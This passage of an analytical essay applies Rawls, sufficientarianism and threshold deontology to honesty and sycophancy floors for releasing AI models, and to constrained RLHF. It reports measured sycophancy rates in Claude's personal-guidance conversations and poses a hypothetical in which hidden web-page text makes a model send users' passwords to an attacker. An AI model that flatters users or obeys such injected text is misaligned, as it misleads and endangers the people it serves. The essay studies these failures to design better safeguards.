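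Measurement error is a weaker reason to ignore gains. Suppose two models are equal except that one scores a point higher on honesty, and the difference is within the test's margin of error. If the test carries any information, the higher-scoring model is still somewhat more likely to be the more honest one, and the developer gives up nothing by choosing it. Error matters more when the developer has to give up some other benefit. With the original weights, a one-point error in honesty can outweigh a third of a point of real usefulness. This is a reason to give a noisy measure less weight, and to give it none only if the test can't distinguish the models at all.

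Ignoring small differences can also leave the developer without a consistent choice. Suppose it disregards any difference in honesty of less than two points, and three models have the same score for non-sycophancy:

| Model | Honesty | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| K | 86.0 | 80.4 |
| L | 87.5 | 80.2 |
| M | 89.0 | 80.0 |

K beats L on usefulness because their difference in honesty is too small to count. L beats M for the same reason. But M is three points more honest than K, which is enough to count. That adds 0.6 to M's weighted score, while K's extra usefulness adds only 0.24 to K's. So M beats K, and each model loses to one of the others. If the developer counts every difference in honesty, M wins outright, even with honesty's weight halved to 0.1.

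## Guaranteed minimums: Rawls, sufficiency and whom a floor protects

Simon's house seller sets a minimum for their own benefit. A society can also guarantee a minimum to each of its members, and political philosophers disagree about what it should aim for once everyone has that much. Their disputes about what could justify a particular minimum level and about who receives the guarantee both bear on model releases. The second matters because a release floor usually applies to a model's average behavior.

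### The difference principle and its closest rival

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He calls this imagined choice the original position, and the missing knowledge the veil of ignorance. He argues that people would give equal basic liberties lexical priority. They would then require fair equality of opportunity and allow inequalities of income and wealth only where these most benefit the least advantaged, a condition he calls the difference principle.

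Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains it with a graph of what two groups would earn at different tax rates. The table uses invented numbers of the same general shape, in thousands of dollars a year, for two groups of equal size.

| Tax system | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 20 | 20 | 20 |
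| High tax | 32 | 48 | 40 |
| Middle tax | 28 | 60 | 44 |
| Low tax | 22 | 64 | 43 |

Equal division leaves everyone poor because nobody earns more by learning or using a skill. The difference principle selects the high tax, which gives 32 to the less advantaged, while maximizing the average selects the middle tax.

The rival principle closest to the floor-and-weights rule maximizes average welfare subject to a social minimum. It selects the middle tax if the minimum is 25 and the high tax if the minimum is 30. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls calls it the principle of restricted utility and considers it the strongest competitor to his own. It is one of his "mixed conceptions", which combine his principle of equal liberties with a different principle for distributing everything else (Mandle and Reidy, *Mixed conceptions of justice*, 2015).

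Restricted utility rules out any system that leaves an income below the minimum, however high the average, and selects the highest average among the rest. The difference principle always favors a higher income for the least advantaged, however much they already have. If a fifth tax system gave the two groups incomes of 32.1 and 33, the difference principle would select it over the high tax, although the average would fall from 40 to about 32.6. Lexical priority for honesty would likewise accept a large loss elsewhere for a small gain in honesty.

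### Where the minimum comes from

In section 49 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls admits that mixed conceptions are much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism, because they already protect equal liberties. He objects that their supporters have no principled way to choose the minimum or to adjust it when circumstances change.

Suppose someone wants to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone at least 30. In the example, this person would choose the high tax, as they would with any minimum above 28 and up to 32. If the economy changes and they move the minimum so that the result again matches the difference principle, nobody could tell the two views apart by their conclusions. But they can justify the minimum of 30 only by saying that it seemed reasonable. Rawls claims that this person has not yet said what their conception of justice is. He does not claim that they are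 really following the difference principle, since their judgments might also fit some other standard.

He makes the same complaint about a rule that maximizes the average minus some multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out incomes are. For two groups of equal size, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so it is 8 under the high tax and 16 under the middle tax. The rule selects the middle tax if the multiple is below 0.5, the high tax if it is between 0.5 and 2.5, and equal division if it is above 2.5, even though equal division makes both groups poorer than the high tax would. Someone has to pick the multiple, and the rule doesn't specify how.

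Rawls does not regard this as decisive. Every theory relies on intuition somewhere, and he thinks mixed conceptions have great practical value. He objects that their supporters may turn to intuition "too soon".

Release floors are open to the same criticism. In the five-model example, any honesty floor above 82 and up to 86 leads the developer to release B. A developer that had already decided to release B could announce a floor of 85 and call it a safety standard. Publishing the floor before testing the candidates would prevent this, but the developer would still need a reason for choosing 85 that does not depend on the candidates, such as an estimate of how much harm a given rate of lying would cause.

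The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued for a social minimum based on people's basic needs. Pomona College's *Rawls and a social minimum* summarizes his argument that Rawls's own assumptions lead more naturally to this minimum than to the difference principle. People in the original position choose once and for all, so they should agree only to terms they could keep in whatever circumstances they ended up in. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. Someone who can't feed a family might be unable to keep it, and guaranteeing basic needs removes that danger. Waldron argued that Rawls had not shown why avoiding these strains would require the higher minimum that the difference principle provides.

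In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls accepted that a minimum based on need is a real alternative to the difference principle. He still found it vague, and he doubted that it was enough, because people whose needs are met may not rebel but may still feel that society has little to do with them and withdraw from public life.

His original complaint therefore works only against a minimum that nobody can give a reason for. Once someone gives a reason, critics have to argue about it. If basic needs cost 25 in the example, restricted utility selects the middle tax, and the less advantaged can ask why they should live on 28 instead of 32 so that richer people can have 60 instead of 48.

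### Does fairness require stopping at the high tax?

Rawls answers that question by appealing to reciprocity, the idea that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off. He starts from equal division, because citizens are equals. Both groups gain by moving from there to the high tax. Moving on to the middle tax would leave the less advantaged 4 worse off, so he argues that the more advantaged should agree to stop at the high tax.

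Otsuka objects that this conclusion depends on the order in which Rawls compares the options. The middle tax is also better than equal division for both groups, by 8 for the less advantaged and 40 for the more advantaged. If society makes that comparison first, moving from the middle tax to the high tax would leave the more advantaged 12 worse off, and they could object that others gained at their expense. The tax systems are alternatives, and a society need not consider the highest rates first.

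This seems right, and it removes one of Rawls's main arguments against restricted utility. Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but with a more personal kind of reciprocity, which takes into account whether particular people are worse off than they could have been.

The order of releases can also affect which model a developer ends up with. Suppose the developer requires every update to be at least as good as the current model on every measure. In the five-model example, A meets this requirement, with 90 for honesty, 95 for non-sycophancy and 72 for usefulness. So would a new model, N, with scores of 89, 94 and 80. Either could replace the current model, but releasing one would rule out the other, because A is more honest and N is more useful. With fixed floors of 85 for honesty and 90 for non-sycophancy, both pass and the developer chooses between them by weighted score, so the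 order makes no difference.

### What people choose when they don't know their place

Rawls's prediction about the original position can be tested, at least roughly. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) describes an experiment that approximated it. Participants had to agree on a principle for distributing income from behind a veil of ignorance about their own share. The researchers tested whether groups would agree unanimously and whether they would choose the difference principle.

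The main options in experiments of this kind are to

- maximize the lowest income, as the difference principle requires
- maximize the average income
- maximize the average while keeping every income above a floor
- maximize the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In the tax example, the first option selects the high tax and the second selects the middle tax. The third selects either, depending on the floor. The fourth selects the high tax if the largest permitted gap is 20.

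Angry Bear's *Rawls Part III* (2003), an economics blog post, gives results for 83 groups. Only one group chose to maximize the lowest income, and ten chose to maximize the average. The other 72 chose something in between, accepting a lower minimum than they could have had in return for a higher average. Some of these 72 may have limited the gap between incomes instead of setting a floor, so the share of all groups that chose a floor could be up to 87%.

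When researchers repeated the experiment with Polish students, most groups again agreed, and they chose to maximize the average above a floor. Participants also favored that rule in their individual rankings and choices. Angry Bear describes a similar study in India, where students accepted lower average and maximum incomes in exchange for a higher minimum, but gave up much less than the difference principle would require.

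These results are good evidence that people readily agree on raising the average once a floor is guaranteed, but they are weaker evidence about what is just. Rawls's imagined parties choose the terms of their whole lives, while the unluckiest student in a laboratory only ends up with a small payment. People with so little to lose may be more willing to accept a low minimum. A group that chooses a floor also has to decide how high to set it, so Rawls's question about what determines the level remains open even if floors are popular.

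### Having enough

Some philosophers, called sufficientarians, believe that a minimum is most of what justice requires. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more. Roger Crisp later based the threshold on compassion, suggesting that an impartial and compassionate observer would give priority to the worse off only while they were badly off.

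Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separates two claims within it. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, summarizes them. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold. The negative thesis is that certain further requirements about distribution are irrelevant. Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them. (Priority here means giving more weight to a benefit the worse off the person who receives it.)

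The negative thesis is hard to accept when a gain above the threshold makes nobody worse off. If everyone has enough and a city has money left over, a sufficientarian like Frankfurt has no reason of justice to give it to a schoolteacher rather than a billionaire. Setting the threshold very high would avoid this result, but then many fairly comfortable people would have a claim as urgent as that of people in poverty.

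Casal also criticizes strong versions of the positive thesis, which can give too much importance to reaching the threshold. Suppose 100 units of some good is enough. One person has 99, and a thousand people have 40 each. The government can either give the one person another unit or raise each of the thousand to 90. If it wants as many people as possible to have enough, it must help the one person, because none of the thousand would reach 100.

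Counting each person's shortfall, and not just the number of people below the line, fixes this case. But it does not help if the thousand people already have 100 and could each gain 50 more. If reaching the threshold has lexical priority, the single unit still comes first. In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight argues that such views sacrifice benefits that are too large and deny them to too many people. He suggests that sufficientarians could instead balance sufficiency against other considerations.

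Defenders can reasonably reply that, in some of these examples, the numbers 99 and 100 don't stand for anything specific. If the threshold is having safe water, crossing it is a large benefit, and describing the change as one unit is misleading. This reply depends on finding a line where something important changes. *Justice, Thresholds and Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021) treats the worry that there may be no such line as one of five common objections to the view. The worry is serious for honesty scores, because lying does not suddenly get worse just below a floor.

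The floor-and-weights rule is consistent with the positive thesis but not the negative one, since honesty keeps some weight above the floor. Liam Shields similarly holds that reasons to benefit people change at the threshold but do not disappear. The rule therefore avoids Casal's first criticism but remains open to the second, because it rules out a model that narrowly misses a floor, however much users would gain from it.

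### What a floor on an average protects

A social minimum is a guarantee to each person. A minimum standard for a model's sycophancy usually limits an average over many conversations, which is a weaker guarantee.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows that an average rate of sycophancy can hide much higher rates on some topics. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier, itself a version of Claude, assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

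With a maximum overall rate of 10%, Claude would have passed. With a maximum of 15% in each domain, it would have failed in two of the nine domains that Anthropic distinguished. (Anthropic used the figures to decide what to train on and did not set a maximum.)

Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they contributed 3 of the 9 percentage points in the overall sycophancy rate. The combined rate in the other domains was about 7%. Suppose an update raised the rate for relationships from 25% to 35% and lowered it elsewhere from 7% to 5%. The overall rate would fall to 8.6%, and a developer looking only at that number would see an improvement.

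An overall sycophancy rate weights each domain by its share of conversations, so a gain in a common domain can offset a loss in a rarer one. The developer has prevented usefulness from making up for sycophancy, but it still allows good career advice to make up for bad relationship advice. A domain with 1% of conversations has almost no protection, since a model could flatter every user in it and add at most one percentage point to the overall rate.

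A separate floor for each domain prevents this, but it can exclude the model with the least sycophancy overall. In the next table, Model 1 has the rates that Anthropic found for relationships and spirituality. The other rates are invented, as is the assumption that 5% of conversations are about spirituality.

| Model | Relationships (12%) | Spirituality (5%) | Everything else (83%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
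| 1 | 25% | 38% | 5% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 14% | 15% | 11% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 2% | 7.3% |

A 10% limit on the overall sycophancy rate excludes only Model 2. A 15% limit in each domain, counting "everything else" as one domain, excludes the other two models. In 10,000 conversations, Model 2 would be sycophantic in 1,156 and Model 3 in 726. Choosing Model 2 over Model 3 would therefore prevent 317 sycophantic conversations about relationships and spirituality but add 747 about everything else.

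Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the sycophancy does. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. If such replies typically do more than about 2.4 times (747/317) as much harm as excessive praise for a business plan, Model 2 is better. If all sycophantic replies do similar harm, Model 3 is better on total harm, though users who ask about relationships could still complain that they bear most of it. A developer could also apply both limits. None of the three models would then pass, so the developer would keep its current model.

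Anthropic faced a similar choice when it decided where to reduce sycophancy in Claude. It focused on relationship guidance because that domain had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Someone who followed Rawls and gave priority to the worst-off group might have started with spirituality, where the rate of sycophancy was highest. In practice, the two aims did not conflict much. Anthropic tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved across the other domains. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models.

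### Which groups should have their own floor?

Conversations can also be divided by whether the user pushes back. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Users pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains), and Anthropic partly attributes the higher rate of sycophancy there to this. Pushback can't be the main reason unless its effect is much larger in that domain. If pushback adds 9 percentage points, then 6 points more pushback would raise the rate by only about half a point, and the gap between relationships and the rest is about 18 points. Anthropic also suggests that hearing one side of a story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. A developer that set a floor only for conversations with pushback would therefore miss much of the sycophancy in relationship advice.

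Rawls's approach suggests looking for the people with the most to lose. Some users told Claude they were asking an AI because they could not find or afford a professional, and the high-stakes questions in the study included medication doses, infant care and immigration. Anthropic plans evaluations for high-stakes legal, parenting, health and financial questions. Even if the average rate of sycophancy in health conversations is low, users with no professional to ask could still be badly served if most of the others also have a doctor. A developer could separately test how a model treats this group, using scenarios in which the user has nobody else to consult, and set a stricter limit on sycophancy for them.

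Dividing conversations into more groups, each with its own floor, makes a satisfactory model more likely to fail a test by chance. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of nine independent tests, it has a 37% chance of failing at least one. The developer also has to justify the threshold for every extra floor. The best candidates for separate floors are groups where there is already evidence of a high rate of bad answers or where a bad answer could do serious harm.

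Casal's problem arises again if a developer measures partial progress by counting the domains that pass. Suppose no model meets the 15% limit in every domain. The developer would then prefer lowering one domain's figure from 16% to 15% over lowering spirituality's from 38% to 16%. Adding up how far each domain exceeds its limit would give the larger improvement more credit.

Even a floor for every domain does not guarantee each user a minimum. If a model is sycophantic in 15% of relationship conversations, and the conversations are independent, someone who has ten of them has an 80% chance of getting at least one sycophantic answer. The conversations are probably not independent, because a person who pushes back once may do so again. Some users would then get sycophantic answers repeatedly and others almost none, even though the average rate was still 15%. Anthropic's sample of different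 users can't show how often this happens. To find out, a developer would have to follow the same users over many conversations, or simulate users who keep coming back with the same problem.

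## Threshold deontology: when a floor may be overridden

The floor-and-weights rule as described so far has no exceptions. If the only new model falls below a floor, the developer keeps the current one, even when the current one is doing serious damage. The alternative is to allow an override, a decision to release a model that fails a floor. Moral philosophers have long argued about such exceptions for killing, torture and lying. Most people think these acts are wrong even when they would do some good. Many also think that preventing a big enough disaster could justify them, but it is hard to say how big the disaster must be.

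### Constraints that can give way

Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they lead to better results. They call the rules against such acts constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007, revised 2024) gives the example of a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If only outcomes matter, the surgeon should kill the healthy patient, but deontologists say the surgeon must not. A constraint applies to each person's own conduct, so on the usual view nobody may commit one murder to stop other people from committing two.

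Threshold deontologists hold that a constraint, such as the one against torture, applies unless breaking it would avert enough harm. If the threshold for torture is 500 lives, a person may torture someone to save a thousand people but not to save two. Absolutists hold that no consequences can justify breaking a constraint, which is hard to accept if torturing one innocent person is the only way to save a million people from a hidden nuclear bomb.

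The legal philosopher Michael Moore took this position in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article on whether Israel's security service could justify torturing terrorist suspects. In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), his critic Larry Alexander summarizes Moore as holding that the case for breaking a constraint is strongest when doing so averts something horrible, and weaker when it merely makes people well off.

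A threshold can be the same for every constraint or rise with the seriousness of the wrong. On a sliding scale, stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Shelly Kagan for other varieties, and for the complication that the beings a constraint protects may differ in moral status.

In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina propose writing thresholds as mathematical functions. An invented example shows why the form of the function matters. Suppose killing is permissible only if it saves at least 999 more lives than it takes. Justifying one killing then requires saving 1,000 people, but justifying two requires saving only 1,001, so the second victim gets almost no protection. If killing must instead save at least 1,000 lives for each life it takes, one killing still requires saving 1,000 people, but two require saving 2,000.

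Philosophers also disagree about what remains of a constraint once the threshold is passed. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, compares two people whose acts each leave 10,000 more people alive. Claudia, who is rich, gives a million dollars to a charity. Janik kills an innocent bystander because terrorists have hidden a bomb's detonator inside the bystander's body. We would admire Claudia for acting proudly and without hesitation, but find the same attitude disturbing in Janik. Johnson concludes that the constraint still applies to Janik even though he is right to act. He should feel a kind of remorse, and he may owe reparations.

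The same idea helps with release rules. A model that qualifies for an exception written into a floor has passed that floor. If the developer instead overrides the floor, the model has still failed it, and the developer still owes its users an honest model.

### Why that number and not another?

Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. There are 400 versions of the case, with one hostage in the first, two in the second and so on. A threshold deontologist thinks the murder is wrong in the first case and right in the last. Ellis argues that this person seems committed to four claims:

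1. At some number of hostages, n, the murder changes from wrong to right.
2. Nobody can specify n without being arbitrary.
3. n is the boundary between right and wrong.
4. The boundary between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

The examples in the literature do little to show that the threshold for overriding a floor isn't arbitrary. Thomas Nagel suggested fifty deaths as a possible threshold for killing an innocent person, while the Stanford Encyclopedia uses a thousand lives in discussing torture. Ellis thinks no reason could favor a particular number. If the wrongness of murder doesn't come from its consequences, there is no common scale on which to weigh it against a number of deaths. Appealing to a wise person's judgment doesn't help unless that person has some basis for judging.

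A popular reply is that the boundary is vague. No single hair separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald. Ellis accepts that moral boundaries could be like this, but he points out that putting a blurred boundary between 50 and 60 hostages, rather than between 7 and 20, needs a reason just as much as putting a sharp one at 56. Agreement about how to use words can settle where red shades into orange, but it can't settle what is right, since someone must be able to judge that their whole society is mistaken. This seems correct, because vagueness explains why nobody can name an exact number but not why the range is where it is.

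Moore gives a different reply in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018). He argues that the more stringent obligation takes priority in every case, whether the stakes are low or high. The threshold is the point where the obligation to prevent harm becomes more stringent than the obligation not to kill, so he denies that it is a patch added to save the theory from counterexamples. This account treats constraints as very weighty reasons, and it answers the charge that thresholds have nothing to do with the rest of deontology. Moore acknowledges that it still needs a measure of stringency that does not already assume which obligation takes priority.

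If constraints are only weighty reasons, the theory may also turn into a kind of consequentialism. A person who counts a killing they commit as being as bad as a thousand deaths, and who always chooses the least bad total, will kill in almost exactly the cases where a threshold of a thousand lives permits it. Johnson would answer that the two views still differ about what the killer owes afterwards.

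Ellis prefers to model morality on law. A driver who speeds along an empty road to get a heart-attack patient to hospital has a good excuse. People can discuss how urgent the trip must be because speed limits have an aim, roughly to prevent death and injury. That aim gives lawmakers a sensible range, and they can pick an arbitrary point inside it. Many deontologists will reject this solution because it gives up the idea that murder is wrong in itself. A developer can accept it more easily because a release rule is already a policy with an aim.

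### Cases close to the threshold

Alexander also argues that a threshold has strange implications when the stakes are near it. Suppose the threshold for killing is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger. Nobody may kill an innocent person to save them. But if someone puts one more person in danger, 1,000 lives are at stake and the killing becomes permissible. The extra person was safe to begin with, so the killing saves the same 999 people it would have saved before.

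The reverse case is just as awkward. If 1,000 people are in danger and one of them escapes, the killing becomes impermissible and the other 999 die. Alexander also objects more generally, in a passage Johnson quotes, that people who could not be sacrificed below the threshold become "expendable resources" once the stakes reach it.

A sliding scale does not solve these puzzles, because the threshold for killing one innocent person is still some number. A vague threshold softens them, but adding people to the danger could still turn a doubtful case into a clear one. Excluding any danger that someone created in order to reach the threshold helps more. The person the killer pulled in would then not count. This removes the incentive to manipulate the numbers, but it does not resolve the case of the person who escapes.

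A developer could manipulate an override in much the same way. It might hold back a security fix and release it only in a new model that fails the honesty floor, so that rejecting the model would leave users exposed. Any danger that the developer could have removed separately should therefore not count toward justifying an override.

### How a floor differs from a constraint

In threshold deontology, the threshold applies to the harm that would result from obeying a constraint, whereas a floor applies to the protected behavior itself. An honesty floor of 85 specifies how honest a model must be, but not how much harm must result from withholding a model that scores 84 before releasing it is justified. A developer that has only the floor is treating it as absolute, so it needs a separate threshold for that harm if it wants to permit overrides.

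Lowering the honesty floor from 85 to 84 would admit every model that scores 84, including one whose only advantage is better code. With the floor at 85, an override threshold would admit a model that scores 84 only if releasing it would avert enough harm.

A constraint also governs each act, whereas a floor permits a certain rate of bad acts. If a model that just met a floor of 85 behaved the same in use as in testing, it would lie in 150,000 of every million requests of the kind tested. A deontologist would say that a person who lied this often had broken the duty not to lie. Deontologists also think many duties are owed to particular people, so a user who was told one of these lies could have grounds to complain even though the model passed.

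The developer, however, chooses a model that it expects to lie sometimes rather than choosing each lie, which is closer to taking a risk. Some philosophers suggest that a person may act if the chance of breaking a constraint is below a certain level. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, objects that this level seems arbitrary too. It also gives inconsistent results when someone acts many times. If the limit is 5%, an act with a 4% chance of breaking a constraint is permissible. But a hundred such acts, if independent, have a 98% chance of breaking it at least once, so the limit would forbid them as a group. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, defends constraint-based theories against the broader objection that they can't handle risk.

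Across millions of requests, even a very small chance of lying in each one makes it nearly certain that a model will lie to someone. A floor therefore has to tolerate some lies, but the developer can still tell the model never to lie. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, applies its instruction against sycophancy to every reply, even though training will not produce perfect obedience.

The developer may also want a stricter release rule for some acts. For example, it could reject a model that knowingly gives even one false answer about a medication dose during testing, whatever its overall dishonesty rate.

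### A model that fixes a security flaw

Suppose the honesty floor is 85 and the current model scores 88, but it has a serious flaw. When it reads a web page for a user, hidden text on the page can make it send the user's passwords to an attacker. The developer trains a new model without the flaw, but it scores 84. The developer expects to need ten days to train one that also meets the floor.

Under the floor-and-weights rule, the developer keeps the current model for those ten days, even though falling back on it no longer protects users. If the developer also has a security floor, the current model may fail it, in which case neither model is acceptable.

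Suppose users make 100,000 requests a day of the kind the honesty test covers, and models lie as often in use as they do in the test. The new model would lie on 16% of these requests instead of 12%, adding 4,000 lies a day. Suppose also that attackers use the flaw to rob 50 people a day. Over ten days, releasing the new model would add 40,000 lies and prevent 500 thefts, or 80 lies for each theft prevented.

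If a typical theft does more harm than 80 typical lies, releasing the new model does more good than harm. A threshold requires a larger benefit. Suppose the developer will override the honesty floor if the harm averted is at least ten times the harm added, and not otherwise. The developer then releases the new model only if a theft is at least as bad as 800 lies. If a theft is as bad as 200 lies, the developer keeps the floor, even though overriding it would probably help users on balance.

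Before doing so, the developer should check whether anything else would stop the thefts. Janik has no other way to reach the detonator, but a software company usually has several options. It might turn off web browsing for ten days, filter out hidden text, or restore an older model that passes both floors. If turning off browsing would prevent the thefts and cause only inconvenience, there is no case for an override.

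### What an override clause should specify

A developer that wants to allow for such cases should write the conditions down before it has a model it wants to release. For the example above, the clause might be:

> The developer may release a model that scores from 83 up to 85 for honesty if this would prevent serious harm already happening to users, no safer measure would prevent it, and the harm prevented is at least ten times the harm added. The head of safety and an outside reviewer must both approve. The release lasts at most 14 days. On the first day, the developer publishes the model's score, the floor, the general reason for the release and its end date.

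The clause counts only serious harm that is already happening. Better coding ability would not count, however much users wanted it, and neither would a competitor's new model. Without this limit, a large enough gain in usefulness could justify an exception, as with the penalty discussed earlier. The lower limit of 83 keeps part of the guarantee even in an emergency. The developer could also use a sliding scale, requiring twenty times the harm for a model that scores below 84.

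The factor of ten allows for mistaken estimates. Without such a reason, Ellis's objection would apply to it too. If a developer's past estimates of harm averted were often three to five times too high, then with a factor of two it would approve many releases that did more harm than good. A factor of a thousand would prevent an override in almost every real emergency. These problems justify a factor somewhere between two and a thousand, though the choice of ten is arbitrary. The developer can revise the factor when it learns how accurate its estimates are.

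The people who approve a release should not gain from launching it. In April 2025, OpenAI let favorable test results outweigh its testers' doubts, and the staff who wanted to launch could have used an override clause to do the same. Requiring two people to agree makes this harder, particularly if one works outside the company.

The time limit matters because an emergency can end while the model stays in use. The clause should also specify what happens if the replacement is late. In this case, the developer could turn off browsing and go back to the old model, so that missing its own deadline does not give it a reason for another override.

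Disclosure lets users take more care with the model's answers, and it lets outsiders check whether the developer kept to its end date. The developer should not publish instructions for exploiting a flaw that some users still face, so the first notice can describe the problem in general terms, with details to follow after the repair. Johnson's point about reparations also applies. If the developer later finds the model gave false answers on a serious matter, it should tell the people who received them.

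### Would developers use the clause too often?

The main objection to any override clause is that people will find emergencies when they want to release a model. Suppose 50 models narrowly miss a floor, and only one would avert enough harm to justify an override. If reviewers correctly approve that one and wrongly approve 10% of the others, they will approve about six models, five of them by mistake. Even fairly careful reviewers can be wrong in most of the overrides they grant, because real emergencies are rare.

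Whether the clause is still worth having depends on how long the mistaken overrides last. In the security example, if a theft is as bad as 1,000 lies, the justified override prevents harm equal to 500,000 lies and adds 40,000 lies, for a net benefit of 460,000. Suppose each of the five mistaken overrides adds 4,000 lies a day and prevents nothing. With a 14-day limit, they add 280,000 lies, so the clause still does more good than harm. That stops being true if each one lasts longer than 23 days.

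A developer could avoid these mistakes by having no override clause. Some philosophers have taken similar positions on moral emergencies. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that a truly moral person would not even consider breaking a constraint to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams thought that some situations are beyond morality and that people in them simply act. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats both positions as evasions, and a company would have trouble following either. If users were losing their passwords and a repair was ready, managers would probably release it even if the policy forbade it. Without a clause, they would have no limit on how dishonest the model could be and no date for withdrawing it.

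An override clause therefore makes most sense for a developer that would break its own rule in an emergency anyway. It makes less sense for a developer that can nearly always switch off a dangerous feature, since that developer gives up little by keeping its floors absolute. Either developer can publish a count of its overrides. If a developer overrides the same floor three times in a year, it probably has a training problem or has set the floor in the wrong place, and it should address that openly instead of approving a fourth override.

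## Floors inside training and text generation

A developer that keeps overriding an honesty floor could change how it trains its models so that more pass. Fixed reward weights let extra user approval make up for lost correctness throughout training. Researchers have developed methods that put a limit on bad behavior while a model trains or writes an answer. These limits resemble release floors, but they apply to scores that other models assign, usually to an average of those scores.

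### A weight that adjusts itself

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a developer trains a reward model to predict which ones they prefer. Constrained RLHF adds a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a compact statement of the problem:

> maximize the average of R(x, y)
>
> subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ d

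Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, R is the reward, C is the cost and d is the limit. Most versions also penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, because a model that drifts too far may produce nonsense that scores well.

A release rule can simply reject a model that breaks a limit. Training has to improve one model gradually, and its early versions may all break the limit. The Lagrangian method therefore replaces the limit with an adjustable penalty. It scores each response as R − λ(C − d), where the multiplier λ is never negative, and repeats these steps:

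1. The model responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. Training makes responses with high combined scores more likely.
3. The developer's software estimates the new average cost. If this is above the limit, λ rises in proportion to the excess. If it is below, λ falls in proportion to the slack, but not below zero.

For example, suppose a client wants good news in a press release. A false statement has a reward of 8 and a cost of 4, while a true one has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2. The limit on average cost is 0, λ starts at 0.5, and each step adds a quarter of the average cost to λ. The shares of false statements in the table are invented.

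| Step | λ | Score if false | Score if true | False statements after update | Average cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 60% | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 20% | −0.8 | 0.95 |

In step 1, λ is so low that training favors lying. The average cost is above the limit, so λ rises until the true statement scores higher. By step 3 the model is within the limit and λ falls, which reduces the true statement's lead from 1.9 points to 0.7.

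The multiplier is therefore a weight on cost that adjusts itself. *BeaverTails* (2023), an early application of the method, describes it similarly. If the process settled, λ would end at 5/6, where the two statements score the same, and a third of the model's statements would be false. A fixed weight could not reliably produce this mixture. Ignoring the penalty for drifting, the model would score best by always lying if λ were fixed below 5/6, and by never lying if it were fixed above.

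The final λ is also the limit's Kuhn-Tucker multiplier, the reward given up per unit of cost. Making another 10% of the statements false would add 0.5 to the average reward and 0.6 to the average cost, so λ is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6.

If lying earned the model little extra reward, its average cost would stay below the limit and λ would fall toward zero. Training would then give almost no credit for further honesty. A developer that wants to give some credit for honesty beyond what the limit requires, as the floor-and-weights rule does, also has to include honesty in the reward.

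### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Paid annotators labeled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed somewhat more often on these separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

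The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model learned to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Training took three rounds, and the limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round, the researchers also attacked the language model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) later used the same kind of multiplier for models that handle images as well as text.

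The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final model as more helpful than Alpaca-7B. These large improvements can't all be attributed to the limit, because each round added new data as well as more training under the limit.

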